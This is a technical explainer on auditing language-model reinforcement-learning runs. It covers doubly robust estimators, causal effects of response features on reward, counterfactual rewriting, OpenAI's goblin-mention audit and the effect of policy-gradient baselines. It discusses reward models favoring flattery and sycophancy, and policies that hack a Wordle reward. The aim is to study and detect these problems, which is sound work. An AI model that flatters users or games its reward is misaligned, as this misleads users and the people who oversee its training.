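When the prediction and the weights are both wrong, combining them can also give a worse estimate than using one alone. In the last row of the table, the combined estimate of 0.52 is further from the truth than the 0.20 that the same weights give without a prediction. But if the prediction is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the combined estimate is 0.40, which is closer to the truth than either component alone. Even correct weights don't guarantee an improvement. In a small test environment known to favor the direct method, Farajtabar and colleagues report errors of 0.06 for the direct method, 0.56 for weighting and 0.90 for the doubly robust estimator, with 512 logged episodes. It makes sense to calculate all three estimates and to investigate any differences larger than chance would explain.

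### Why the predictor needs separate data

PPO runs already train a reward predictor, the critic, but reusing it can bias the estimate because it was trained on the rollouts under audit. Suppose a predictor has memorized the reward of every logged response and returns 0.8 for anything else. Its average prediction for the new responses in step 2 is 0.8. Its errors on the logged responses are all zero, so the correction is zero too, and the estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.33 even though the weights are right.

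Sample splitting prevents this. The auditor fits the predictor on one half of the log and computes the correction on the other half. The memorizing predictor now returns 0.8 for the logged responses as well, so the correction includes its errors and the estimate is 0.33 again, as in the first row of the table. To avoid wasting half the data, Jiang and Li divide the log into several parts, compute the correction on each part using a predictor fitted on the rest, and average the results. If the auditor also estimates the weights, the classifier must be fitted on separate data in the same way.

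Dudík and colleagues skipped this step in one experiment because they thought the dependence was probably weak. That assumption is reasonable for their linear predictor, but much less so for a neural network that can memorize its training data.

A critic's predictions for a batch are safe to reuse if it made them before training on that batch, because they can't reflect the batch's rewards. A critic saved at the end of the run has trained on every batch's rewards. Using the earlier predictions requires the critic's weights from that point, because step 2 also needs predictions for new responses. In the sequential version, a further difficulty is that the critic learned to predict the future reward of the policy in training, which may differ from the target policy's future reward from the same point.

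Jiang and Li point out that the choice of target should not depend on the data either. An auditor who searches a log for the behavior with the largest apparent effect on reward and then estimates that effect from the same log will tend to overstate it. Searching one part of the log and estimating on another avoids this.

### Variants, and weights without probabilities

In one variant, Farajtabar and colleagues fit the reward predictor to minimize the variance of the final estimate instead of the ordinary prediction error. If the target policy always picks one action, this means weighting each example whose logged action matches the target policy's by $(1-p)/p^2$ instead of $1/p$, where $p$ is the action's probability under the logging policy. An example with a probability of 0.1 then counts 45 times as much as one with a probability of 0.5, instead of five times. On a dataset of handwritten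 digits with random logging, this reduced the typical error from 0.031 to 0.014.

A simpler option is to cap the weights. The bias this adds to a doubly robust estimate scales with the prediction error, so it is small if the predictions are good.

*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) avoids the long product of ratios by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. The bias is again the average of a product of two errors. The method is less helpful for language models because a state is the entire text so far, so the ratio of visits to it is the same long product. It could help only if the auditor grouped different texts into the same state.

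OTROPE evaluates a new model when people have rated only an older model's responses and neither model's token probabilities are available. It represents each prompt and response as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. It then weights the older model's responses so that the weighted group lies as close as possible to the new model's responses. This is an optimal transport problem, which looks for the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The weights then correct the predictions of a group of small AI judges, just as importance weights would.

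Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on two collections of human preferences. A model's score was the share of comparisons its responses won against other models' responses. The table shows the average error over ten repetitions when a weighted combination of the judges supplied the predictions.

| Method | RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
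|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Unweighted correction | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

OTROPE did best in every column, though its errors varied more between repetitions on RewardBench 2. Replacing the neural text representation with simple word statistics reduced the doubly robust estimator's error for GPT-4 from 0.088 to 0.023 and OTROPE's from 0.049 to 0.013. With majority voting among the judges, the doubly robust estimator was slightly better for GPT-4.

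The doubly robust estimates in this comparison used weights from a classifier because the true probabilities were unavailable, so the comparison doesn't show that OTROPE would do better on a training log that has exact probabilities. OTROPE's guarantee also requires either accurate predictions or prediction errors that change smoothly with meaning. That could be a problem in an audit of flattery. Adding a compliment to a response may barely change its meaning, so OTROPE could give a lot of weight to flattering responses when estimating the reward of a policy that never flatters.

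### Published uses on language-model logs

As of December 2026, no published audit of a language-model training run appears to use a doubly robust estimator. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) surveys related work and cites doubly robust methods for learning from preferences and for correcting AI judges with a small number of human ratings. Its discussion of safety audits concerns a different problem, inferring from a model's outputs what reward function the model is optimizing. Several reward functions can explain the same outputs, so the paper suggests estimating the range of possible ones.

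*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) applies direct and doubly robust estimators to logs of language-model use, but it compares models rather than studying a training run. The closest existing practice is in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining. It recommends saving every rollout with its separate rewards and flags for particular behaviors, so that developers can answer new questions about old runs. It audits runs by reading and counting these records, without estimating what reward another policy would have received.

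Using a doubly robust estimator to audit a run is therefore still a proposal. The Wordle game would be a good first test, as Roussel suggests. The hacking policies had effective sample sizes near zero, so most of each estimate would have to come from a predictor fitted on separate games. The test would show how well that predictor estimates the reward of play that rarely appears in the log.

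## Whether the reward favors a behavior or something that accompanies it

In the running example, flattering responses get higher rewards only because they are correct more often. In a real run, the scorer may be a neural network whose exact scoring criteria nobody knows, so an auditor must use data to determine whether it rewards flattery itself or something that tends to accompany it. One approach is to treat the behavior like a drug in a medical trial and estimate how much the behavior itself changes the reward.

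### The advantage as the causal effect of one action

Reinforcement learning already uses a quantity of this kind. The causal effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome under some alternative. A policy usually has many possible actions, so someone has to choose the alternative. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, compare an action with what normally happens from the same point. For a token $y_t$ in a response to prompt $x$, this gives

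$$A_t=\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,\,y_{\le t}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,\,y_{<t}]$$

which is the advantage. The comparison needs no correction for confounders (factors that affect both the treatment and the outcome), because Pan and colleagues consider only environments that the agent observes completely. Text generation usually meets this condition. The model draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text so far, so every token is a small randomized experiment.

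Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show that the total reward of an episode equals the average reward from its starting point, plus the advantages of the agent's actions, plus similar terms for random events in the environment. They call the agent's share skill and the environment's share luck. If a coding agent's search happens to return the exact fix it needs, the resulting gain in reward is luck and should not be credited to the agent's other actions in that episode. When a model writes a single response for a program to check, there is no luck after the prompt, so the reward equals the average reward for that prompt plus the advantages of all the response's tokens.

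Adding up the advantages of the flattering tokens doesn't show whether the reward favors flattery, because the total depends on where the compliment comes. If the compliment comes at the end, the answer has already determined the reward, so the compliment has an advantage of zero. If compliments come first, with the same four probabilities as before, the model answers correctly 75 percent of the time after a compliment. The compliment then has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, while a plain opening has an advantage of 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17. Forcing the model to open with a compliment and letting it continue would raise its average reward, even though deleting the compliment from a finished response would still leave that response's reward unchanged.

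A behavior that spreads over many tokens is even harder to audit. A flattering tone can build up over several sentences, so no single choice is the treatment. Once the opening makes more praise likely, later praise may have almost no advantage of its own. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones. If the model praises the user more warmly after solving the problem, correctness affects both the tone and the reward, which makes it a confounder. An auditor therefore needs to define the effect of a feature of the whole text.

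### Natural and isolated effects

The natural effect of a behavior is the effect of the behavior together with everything that usually accompanies it. *Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) defines this effect for readers' reactions to a text. When the reaction is replaced by a scorer's reward, the natural effect is the raw difference in average reward between responses with and without the behavior. In the example, this difference is 0.42 for flattery.

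The isolated effect is the effect of the behavior with the rest of the text held fixed. Let $z$ be everything in the response apart from the behavior, and let $r(1,z)$ and $r(0,z)$ be the rewards with and without it. The definition in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P^*}\big[r(1,z)-r(0,z)\big]$$

where $P^*$ is one mix of surrounding text, used for both terms. In the flattery example, the isolated effect is zero.

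The isolated effect can depend on the choice of $P^*$. Suppose the scorer adds a bonus of 0.1 for flattery, but only in correct responses. Half of all responses are correct, so the isolated effect averaged over the whole log is 0.05. Three-quarters of the flattering responses are correct, so the effect is 0.075 when averaged over the text that normally surrounds flattery.

In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues preferred natural effects because features of real text rarely occur alone. Optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, for example, and it is hard to say what optimism without positive emotion would mean. In their 2025 paper, they argue for isolating effects when someone has to act on the result. If a model's factual errors tend to come with inflammatory language, a developer who wants to change readers' reactions needs to know which of the two causes those reactions.

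An auditor needs both numbers. The natural effect better predicts what will become more common, because an update that applies one weight to a whole response reinforces everything in it, as happened with flattery in the example. The isolated effect shows whether the scorer needs fixing. If the isolated effect is zero, the scorer does not reward flattery itself, though the developer could still add a penalty for it or change the training data.

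The natural effect can also hide a flaw in the scorer. Suppose the scorer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a compliment, and flattering responses are correct 40 percent of the time and plain ones 50 percent. Both kinds then average 0.5, so the natural effect is zero, but the isolated effect is 0.1. If the model later learns to answer every question correctly, only the compliment will make scores differ, and the natural effect will also rise to 0.1.

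The auditor also has to decide what counts as part of the behavior. If flattery includes agreeing with a user's false claim, it makes the answer wrong, and comparing only equally correct answers would exclude the harm the auditor is studying. It would then be better to hold fixed only features that the flattery doesn't change, such as the topic.

Natural effects can change when the surrounding text changes. *Text-Transport* uses reactions to one collection of texts to estimate the average reaction to a second, giving more weight to texts that resemble the second collection. The weights come either from a classifier or from the probabilities of a language model prompted to imitate each collection. The table shows the error as a share of the normal spread of reactions. The simple baseline is a predictor trained on one collection and applied to the other.

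| Method | Amazon reviews | Sentences rated for emotion | Hate speech comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prediction | 0.073 | 0.903 | 0.351 |
| Weights from a classifier | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.257 |
| Weights from a language model | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.943 |

In the Amazon test, the classifier's weights used the true probabilities, so that result is a best case. On the other datasets, each kind of weight did well once and badly once. An auditor who wants the natural effect of flattery late in a run should therefore calculate it from late rollouts, if they exist, rather than reuse the value from early ones.

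### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The easiest confounder to remove is the prompt. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of easy questions and 10 percent of hard ones correctly, and flatters the user in 80 percent of its responses to easy questions and 20 percent of its responses to hard ones. Suppose also that flattery is independent of correctness within each kind of question, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the log contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions, flattering responses still have an average reward of 0.74 and plain ones 0.26, because most flattering responses are to easy questions.

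To avoid this, the auditor subtracts the average reward of plain responses from that of flattering responses to the same prompt, then averages the differences over prompts. The result here is zero. GRPO logs suit this method because they contain several responses to each prompt, but the auditor has to leave out prompts where all or none of the responses are flattering.

This comparison still gives a natural effect. The original flattery example has only one prompt, and its difference of 0.42 comes from correctness, which varies between responses to that prompt. The auditor can remove the 0.42 difference by comparing flattering and plain responses only when both are correct or both are wrong.

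Comparing responses to the same prompt also can't show how the prompt itself affects the scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) studies pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic details irrelevant to the task. Standard reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but increased the differences between its responses to the two prompts, partly because the demographic cues affected the reward model's scores. All responses in a GRPO group share a prompt and therefore the same cues, so an auditor would have to change the prompt and rescore the same responses to find this problem.

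### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Matching on correctness works when the auditor knows that correctness is the confounder and can measure it. Real responses also differ in length, detail, tone and many other ways, and few pairs match on all of them. Lin and colleagues estimate isolated effects in four steps:

1. Represent the rest of each text as a list of numbers, such as counts of different kinds of words or an embedding from a language model.
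2. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the text shows the behavior.
3. Weight each text by one divided by the predicted probability of what it actually did.
4. Train a second model to predict the outcome, and combine it with the weights in a doubly robust estimate.

In the flattery example, 60 percent of correct responses flatter. Flattering, correct responses make up 30 percent of the log and have a weight of 1 / 0.6, while plain, correct responses make up 20 percent and have a weight of 1 / 0.4. Each group contributes 0.5 to the weighted average reward, so the difference is zero, as it should be.

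If the representation leaves out correctness, the estimate returns to 0.42. This is omitted-variable bias, and Lin and colleagues limit its size with

$$|\text{bias}|\le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error of the outcome predictions and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. $C_Y$ describes how much the missing features would improve the predictions, and $C_D$ describes how much they would change the weights. The auditor can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ but has to guess $C_Y$ and $C_D$. Dividing the size of the estimate by $\sigma\nu$ gives a robustness value, the smallest product $C_YC_D$ at which the bias could account for the entire estimate.

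With no adjustment, $\sigma\nu$ in the flattery example is 0.93, so the robustness value is 0.42 / 0.93 = 0.45. Correctness would explain all the remaining error in the predictions, so $C_Y$ is 1. Including it would raise the average squared weight by 25%, from 4.17 to 5.21, and $C_D$ is the square root of that proportional increase, or 0.5. The product $C_Y C_D$ is therefore 0.5, which exceeds the robustness value, so leaving out correctness could account for the whole estimate, and in this example it does.

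Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews. They simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. As they adjusted for more of the other categories, from two up to all nine, the estimates moved closer to the true effects.

Their second test, which was closer to a real audit, used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs and checked the estimates against a clinical trial. Every estimate's 95 percent interval included both the trial's result and zero, so even a good adjustment may leave the sign of an effect uncertain. Compressing two large embeddings to 200 numbers each moved the estimates based on them from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it, so a richer description of the text was not always better.

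A rich description of a response can contain the behavior itself. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) analyze behaviors defined by particular words. If an auditor studies the word "goblin" and gives the classifier an embedding of the full response, the classifier can detect the word and so predict the behavior almost perfectly. Responses with the word then seem to have no comparable responses without it, so overlap fails. Neubrander et al. prove that the share of texts with a predicted probability between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ is at most the lowest possible error rate divided by $\alpha$. If a classifier is wrong about only 1 percent of responses, at most 10 percent of them can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

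Their remedy is to mask the defining words before building the representation. In simulated documents, masking reduced the share of texts with probabilities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 from 99.98 percent to 1.7 percent. The bias of the weighted estimate fell from 0.090 to 0.009, for a true effect of 0.5. On Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, masking also restored overlap, but it didn't always remove the confounding. In the hardest test with a yes-or-no outcome, the bias fell from 0.23 without adjustment to 0.10. Masking is better suited to mentions of goblins than to flattery, because a response can flatter without using any word from a list.

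*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) instead removes information about the behavior from the embedding. This gave considerably better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding. Neubrander and colleagues tested a different method of erasing the behavior, which did no better than making no adjustment because it also erased the confounders. In the flattery example, removing everything that helps predict flattery would also remove correctness and return the estimate to 0.42.

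The difference in setting may explain part of the disagreement. Feldman and colleagues created their texts by strengthening chosen features inside a language model, so they controlled which texts had the behavior. In a training log, the model's own behavior determined which texts were flattering, so whatever predicts flattery is more likely to be a real confounder.

### Rewriting responses, and why to do it twice

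If the scorer still runs, the auditor can remove the behavior from a response and score it again, which avoids having to model the rest of the text. This is trivial when the behavior is a compliment and the scorer is a program that checks the final answer. It is harder with a reward model, because whoever edits the text may change other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, use a language model as the editor and correct for its side effects:

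1. Ask the editor to rewrite a flattering response without the flattery and to change nothing else.
2. Ask it to rewrite the result with the flattery put back.
3. Score both rewritten versions, and subtract the score of the plain one from that of the flattering one.
4. For responses that start out plain, add flattery first and then remove it.
5. Average the differences.

An experiment with movie reviews shows why the second rewrite is necessary. Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should give a review a lower score for typos, but its first letter should make no difference. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked. When it rewrote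 the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions correctly shows that the first letter has no effect.

Across the dataset, both the comparison with the originals and a simple comparison of averages became more biased as the researchers added more typos. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. In another test, they measured the effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to sentiment. The simple comparison changed sharply when they made positive reviews longer than negative ones, but the estimate from two rewrites did not.

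The method requires the editor's side effects to be the same in both directions and to affect the score separately from the behavior. The editor could violate the first condition if it tends to make the whole text more enthusiastic when it adds a compliment but doesn't fully reverse this when it removes the compliment. The method also assumes that the behavior is either present or absent. One neutral response about a fish soup, labeled as negative, scored 0.100. Its positive version scored 0.102. The second rewrite called the soup "disappointing" and scored only 0.051. The estimated effect was therefore 0.052, most of which came from making the response more negative than the original. Reading a sample of the rewrites would catch errors like this.

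Reber and colleagues also compared the methods on leading reward models. Simple averages gave much larger effects than rewriting did for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment. They conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mostly an artifact of simple comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle in an audit. Agent episodes are harder to rewrite, because changing one action could change every later tool result.

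A nonzero isolated effect is not necessarily a flaw, because people may prefer the feature too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite on 100 questions for each of five features and collected human judgments of the same pairs. The models tested chose the response with more list formatting 89.5 percent of the time, but people often preferred it too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 percent of these pairs, compared with more than half of those for jargon and vagueness.

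In tests of sycophancy, language models acting as judges chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did overall, though they often disagreed with people about individual pairs. An auditor who finds that a scorer favors flattery should therefore check what people prefer before changing the scorer.

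Rewriting responses can only test for a flaw that the auditor already suspects. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model, generates possible explanations for each preference, and filters them with counterfactual tests. This produced six candidate flaws, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on examples that targeted these flaws made the reward model less sensitive to them.

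### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's audit of goblin mentions in ChatGPT, published in April 2026, compared rewards within the same task. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many mentions as a response without it.

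That concentration doesn't show that training rewarded mentions of goblins. The Nerdy prompt instructs the model to use playful language and acknowledge the strangeness of the world, so the model would probably mention them more with that prompt under any reward. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt explains part of the pattern.

The more direct evidence came from the training rollouts. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the responses with creature words. Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both creature words and high rewards. The comparison also examines the Nerdy reward separately from the total reward.

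The comparison measures a natural effect, so it doesn't adjust for other differences between responses to the same task. The most obvious difference is playfulness. The scorer was supposed to reward playful language, and a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful than one that doesn't. The result would look much the same whether the scorer rewarded creatures specifically or any whimsical metaphor. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which accurately describes the responses that scored well but doesn't establish which feature raised their scores.

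The right fix depends on whether the scorer favored creature words in particular or whimsy in general. Removing the preference for creature words should be enough in the first case, but in the second the model might replace goblins with some other verbal habit. OpenAI found that the model also overused other words, including "raccoons", "trolls", "ogres" and "pigeons". These fit either explanation, since they are all whimsical names of creatures.

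To help separate the explanations, an auditor could rewrite each goblin metaphor as an equally playful one about a broken umbrella, rewrite that version to put the goblin back, and score both rewrites with the saved Nerdy reward. If the goblin version still scored higher, the reward would favor creatures themselves. An auditor who had only the logs could mask the creature words, rate the playfulness of the remaining text, and compare the rewards of similarly rated responses with and without creatures.

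The write-up also doesn't state how much higher the scores were, how many datasets the audit covered, or how uncertain the results were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 of them positive. If creature words made no difference and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3 percent of the time. But OpenAI doesn't say how many reward signals it examined before singling out this one. If it examined ten, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one would look this lopsided. A coincidence is still unlikely, because the concentration of goblins among Nerdy users had already pointed to this reward.

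The size of the score difference matters more. A tiny but consistent preference would give the same 76.2 percent as a large one, but only a fairly large preference would explain a rapid rise in goblins through the reward alone. Publishing the average difference for each dataset, relative to the normal spread of rewards within a task, would have made this much easier to judge.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concludes that the habit probably transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. Comparing rewards could not have revealed this, because the Nerdy reward never scored responses without the prompt.

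Similar proportional growth is good evidence of transfer, but a shared cause, such as supervised fine-tuning on text that already contains goblins, could also produce it. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and describes a feedback loop in which rewarded responses become training examples for later models. A training run with the same fine-tuning data but without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the spread came from the reward during the original run, but the write-up doesn't report one.

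OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favored goblins, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to suppress the mentions. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but the drop is weak evidence of the reward's effect, because retiring the personality also removed the prompt that had produced most of the mentions.

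## How baselines change which behaviors gain

A developer could remove every unwanted preference from a scorer and still reinforce an unwanted behavior. Before updating the model, the training code subtracts a baseline from the rewards and often rescales the result, and some common ways of doing this change which behaviors gain. Huang and Jiang (2020), in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*, show that the usual policy-gradient formulas are derivatives of off-policy estimators, which helps explain when a baseline is harmless.

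### Each update as a small off-policy estimate

Suppose one policy generated a response $y$ with reward $r$, and a second policy has almost the same weights. The importance-weighted estimate of the second policy's reward is $\omega r$. When the two policies are identical, $\omega$ is 1, and its derivative with respect to the second policy's weights is $\nabla\pi/\pi=\nabla\log\pi$. The derivative of the estimate is therefore $r\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is the simplest policy gradient.

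Other estimators lead to other gradients. The table treats a whole response as one action and writes $\pi'$ for the second policy.

| Estimator | Estimated reward of $\pi'$ | Derivative at the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | $\omega r$ | $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ |
| With a baseline | $b+\omega(r-b)$ | $(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi$ |
| Doubly robust | $\hat r(x,\pi')+\omega\,(r-\hat r(x,y))$ | $(r-\hat r(x,y))\,\nabla\log\pi+\nabla\hat r(x,\pi)$ |

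A baseline is thus a doubly robust estimator whose reward predictor gives every response to a prompt the same value. For episodes with many steps, per-decision importance sampling leads to the standard rule that an action gets credit only for later rewards. Huang and Jiang also compare the variances when the policy's own choices are the only source of randomness. In that case, the doubly robust gradient has no variance if its predictions and their derivatives are exact, while even a perfect baseline leaves some.

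With a simple baseline, applied credit measures how much reward the model would gain by flattering a little more, in the kinds of responses where it already flatters. Suppose the model in the flattery example changes slightly, so that each response's probability is multiplied by $1+\varepsilon(s-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the current rate of flattery. The average reward then rises by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)=0.10\,\varepsilon$, and the applied credit with weight $r-b$ is also 0.10. The rate of flattery rises by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(s)=0.24\,\varepsilon$. Dividing 0.10 by 0.24 gives 0.42, the reward effect from comparing flattering responses with plain ones.

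### Why an independent baseline is harmless on average

For a fixed prompt, the baseline's contribution to the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi]=b\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The first step moves $b$ outside the average, which requires that $b$ not depend on the response. It can depend on the prompt, and Han and Hu note that it can also depend on other responses to the same prompt, because the model samples each response independently. The leave-one-out baseline, which is the average reward of the other responses in the group, meets this condition.

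Subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance, so an independent baseline also leaves the expected applied credit for a prompt unchanged. But baselines that differ between prompts can change a covariance calculated over all prompts together. In the earlier example, the model both flatters more and succeeds more on easy questions than on hard ones, but flattery is unrelated to correctness within either kind. The covariance across the whole log is 0.12 if the code uses the same baseline for both kinds, and zero if it uses each kind's own average. The expected update is the same in both cases, so an auditor should compute applied credit within each prompt and then average.

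The proof also assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated, or that exact importance weights correct for the difference. Many trainers cap these weights. Suppose an old policy generated responses A and B equally often, the current policy writes A with probability 0.8, and both responses earn a reward of 1. The exact weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the expected push on A's logit is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0. If the code caps the weights at 1.2, the push becomes −0.04, and the model moves away from A even though both responses earn the same reward. A baseline of 1 would remove this effect.

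In general, Han and Hu show that a group-mean baseline solves the problem when the code applies one ratio to the whole response. If the code caps a separate ratio for each token, some bias usually remains.

### Baselines that depend on the response

A baseline can differ between responses if the update includes $\nabla\hat r(x,\pi)$, the extra term in the doubly robust row, which restores what subtracting the baseline removed. With a perfect predictor, $r-\hat r$ is zero for every response, so the extra term is the entire update. An auditor who looked only at the weights on the logged responses would then conclude that no behavior was reinforced, even if flattery was rising.

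If the code leaves out the extra term, the baseline changes what the run reinforces. Suppose the predictor scores flattering responses 0.1 higher than plain ones. The applied credit for flattery then falls by 0.1 × 0.24, from 0.10 to 0.076. A large enough difference in the predictions would make the credit negative.

Similar errors have affected published research. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, examined methods that used such baselines to train simulated robots. Several papers had reported large improvements and attributed them to lower variance without bias. When Tucker and colleagues measured the variance, learned baselines that depended on the action did no better than learned baselines that depended only on the state. They then read the papers' code to find out where the improvements had come from:

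- The code for a method called Q-Prop divided the main term by its standard deviation but didn't divide the correction term. On two simulated robots, this biased version did better than TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. After Tucker and colleagues applied the division to both terms, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO.
- Another method had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. The comparison used a poorly trained critic, and an ordinary baseline reduced the variance by a similar amount.
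- The code for that second method also fitted the baseline to the current batch before computing the update. A flexible enough network can memorize the batch's rewards and leave nothing to learn from, as can happen when a doubly robust estimate reuses its training data. The biased version did best on one robot and was unstable on the other.

The bias often helped, which is probably why nobody had noticed it. The experiments used robot simulations, and Tucker and colleagues expect action-dependent baselines to be more useful where a single action can decide the outcome. An audit should take the applied weights from the code or the logs, since the formula in a paper may describe a different update.

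### The same noise but different outcomes

A baseline can affect which behavior comes to dominate even if it leaves the expected update unchanged. Each update uses a finite sample, and the next sample comes from the updated policy, so chance differences in early updates can compound.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separated this effect from noise. The variance of the gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give the same variance. The researchers compared two such baselines on a problem with three actions, which earn rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy learned by natural policy gradient, and at the start it chose the best action less than 1 percent of the time and the worst about 88 percent of the time.

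With the higher baseline, all 15 runs moved to the best action. With the lower one, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the second-best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the second-best action. Chung and colleagues prove that this baseline can make a policy settle permanently on a worse action in a problem where a policy trained with a noisier baseline always finds the best one.

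When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so most updates make the policy more likely to repeat the action it just took. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. When the baseline is high, most updates lower the probability of the sampled action, so the policy becomes more likely to try others. In a test with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 percent of runs got stuck on the action that earned nothing, and larger steps made this more likely.

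Mei and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. They prove that natural policy gradient finds the best action if the baseline is the policy's average reward and the learning rate is suitable. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Lower variance can't explain the benefit, because the variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded with or without this baseline. The effect may be much weaker in a language model, because both proofs concern policies with a short list of actions and a separate parameter for each, and because natural policy gradient is especially prone to committing to one action early.

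Applied credit can miss this kind of reinforcement. If every response gets a reward of 1 and the baseline is zero, all the weights equal 1 and their covariance with flattery is zero. But if a batch happens to contain more flattery than usual, the update will make flattery more likely. An auditor can rule this out by checking that the weights for each prompt average zero. GRPO's advantages average zero for each prompt, at least before clipping and other later steps.

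When rewards are graded, subtracting the group average can reinforce a failed response. Suppose all four responses to a prompt fail, with scores of −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the last response has an advantage of +0.75, and the update makes it more likely. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below the lowest score that counts as correct. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge solutions to coding or math problems. Compared with GRPO, this rule produced models that did better on math after training on coding, and better on coding after training on math.

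Replacing a −2 with a −1 raises the average reward, and by the proof above, a baseline fixed at the correctness threshold would favor the same replacement in expectation. This counts against Garg and colleagues' claim that GRPO's baseline inverts the desired signal. Individual samples have different effects under the two baselines, though, because the higher, fixed one pushes down every failure the model sampled and leaves more probability for responses it hasn't tried, much like the higher baseline in the three-action problem. An auditor who finds positive weights on failed responses should therefore check whether the scorer gives partial credit before suspecting a bug.

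### GRPO's group mean and standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself, so its baseline isn't independent. Fortunately, this has a simple effect. In a group of $G$ responses,

$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

where $\bar r$ is the group mean and $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline. If one response in four is correct, its advantage is 0.75 instead of 1. All advantages shrink by the same factor, so if every group has the same size, the change is equivalent to a lower learning rate and favors no behavior.

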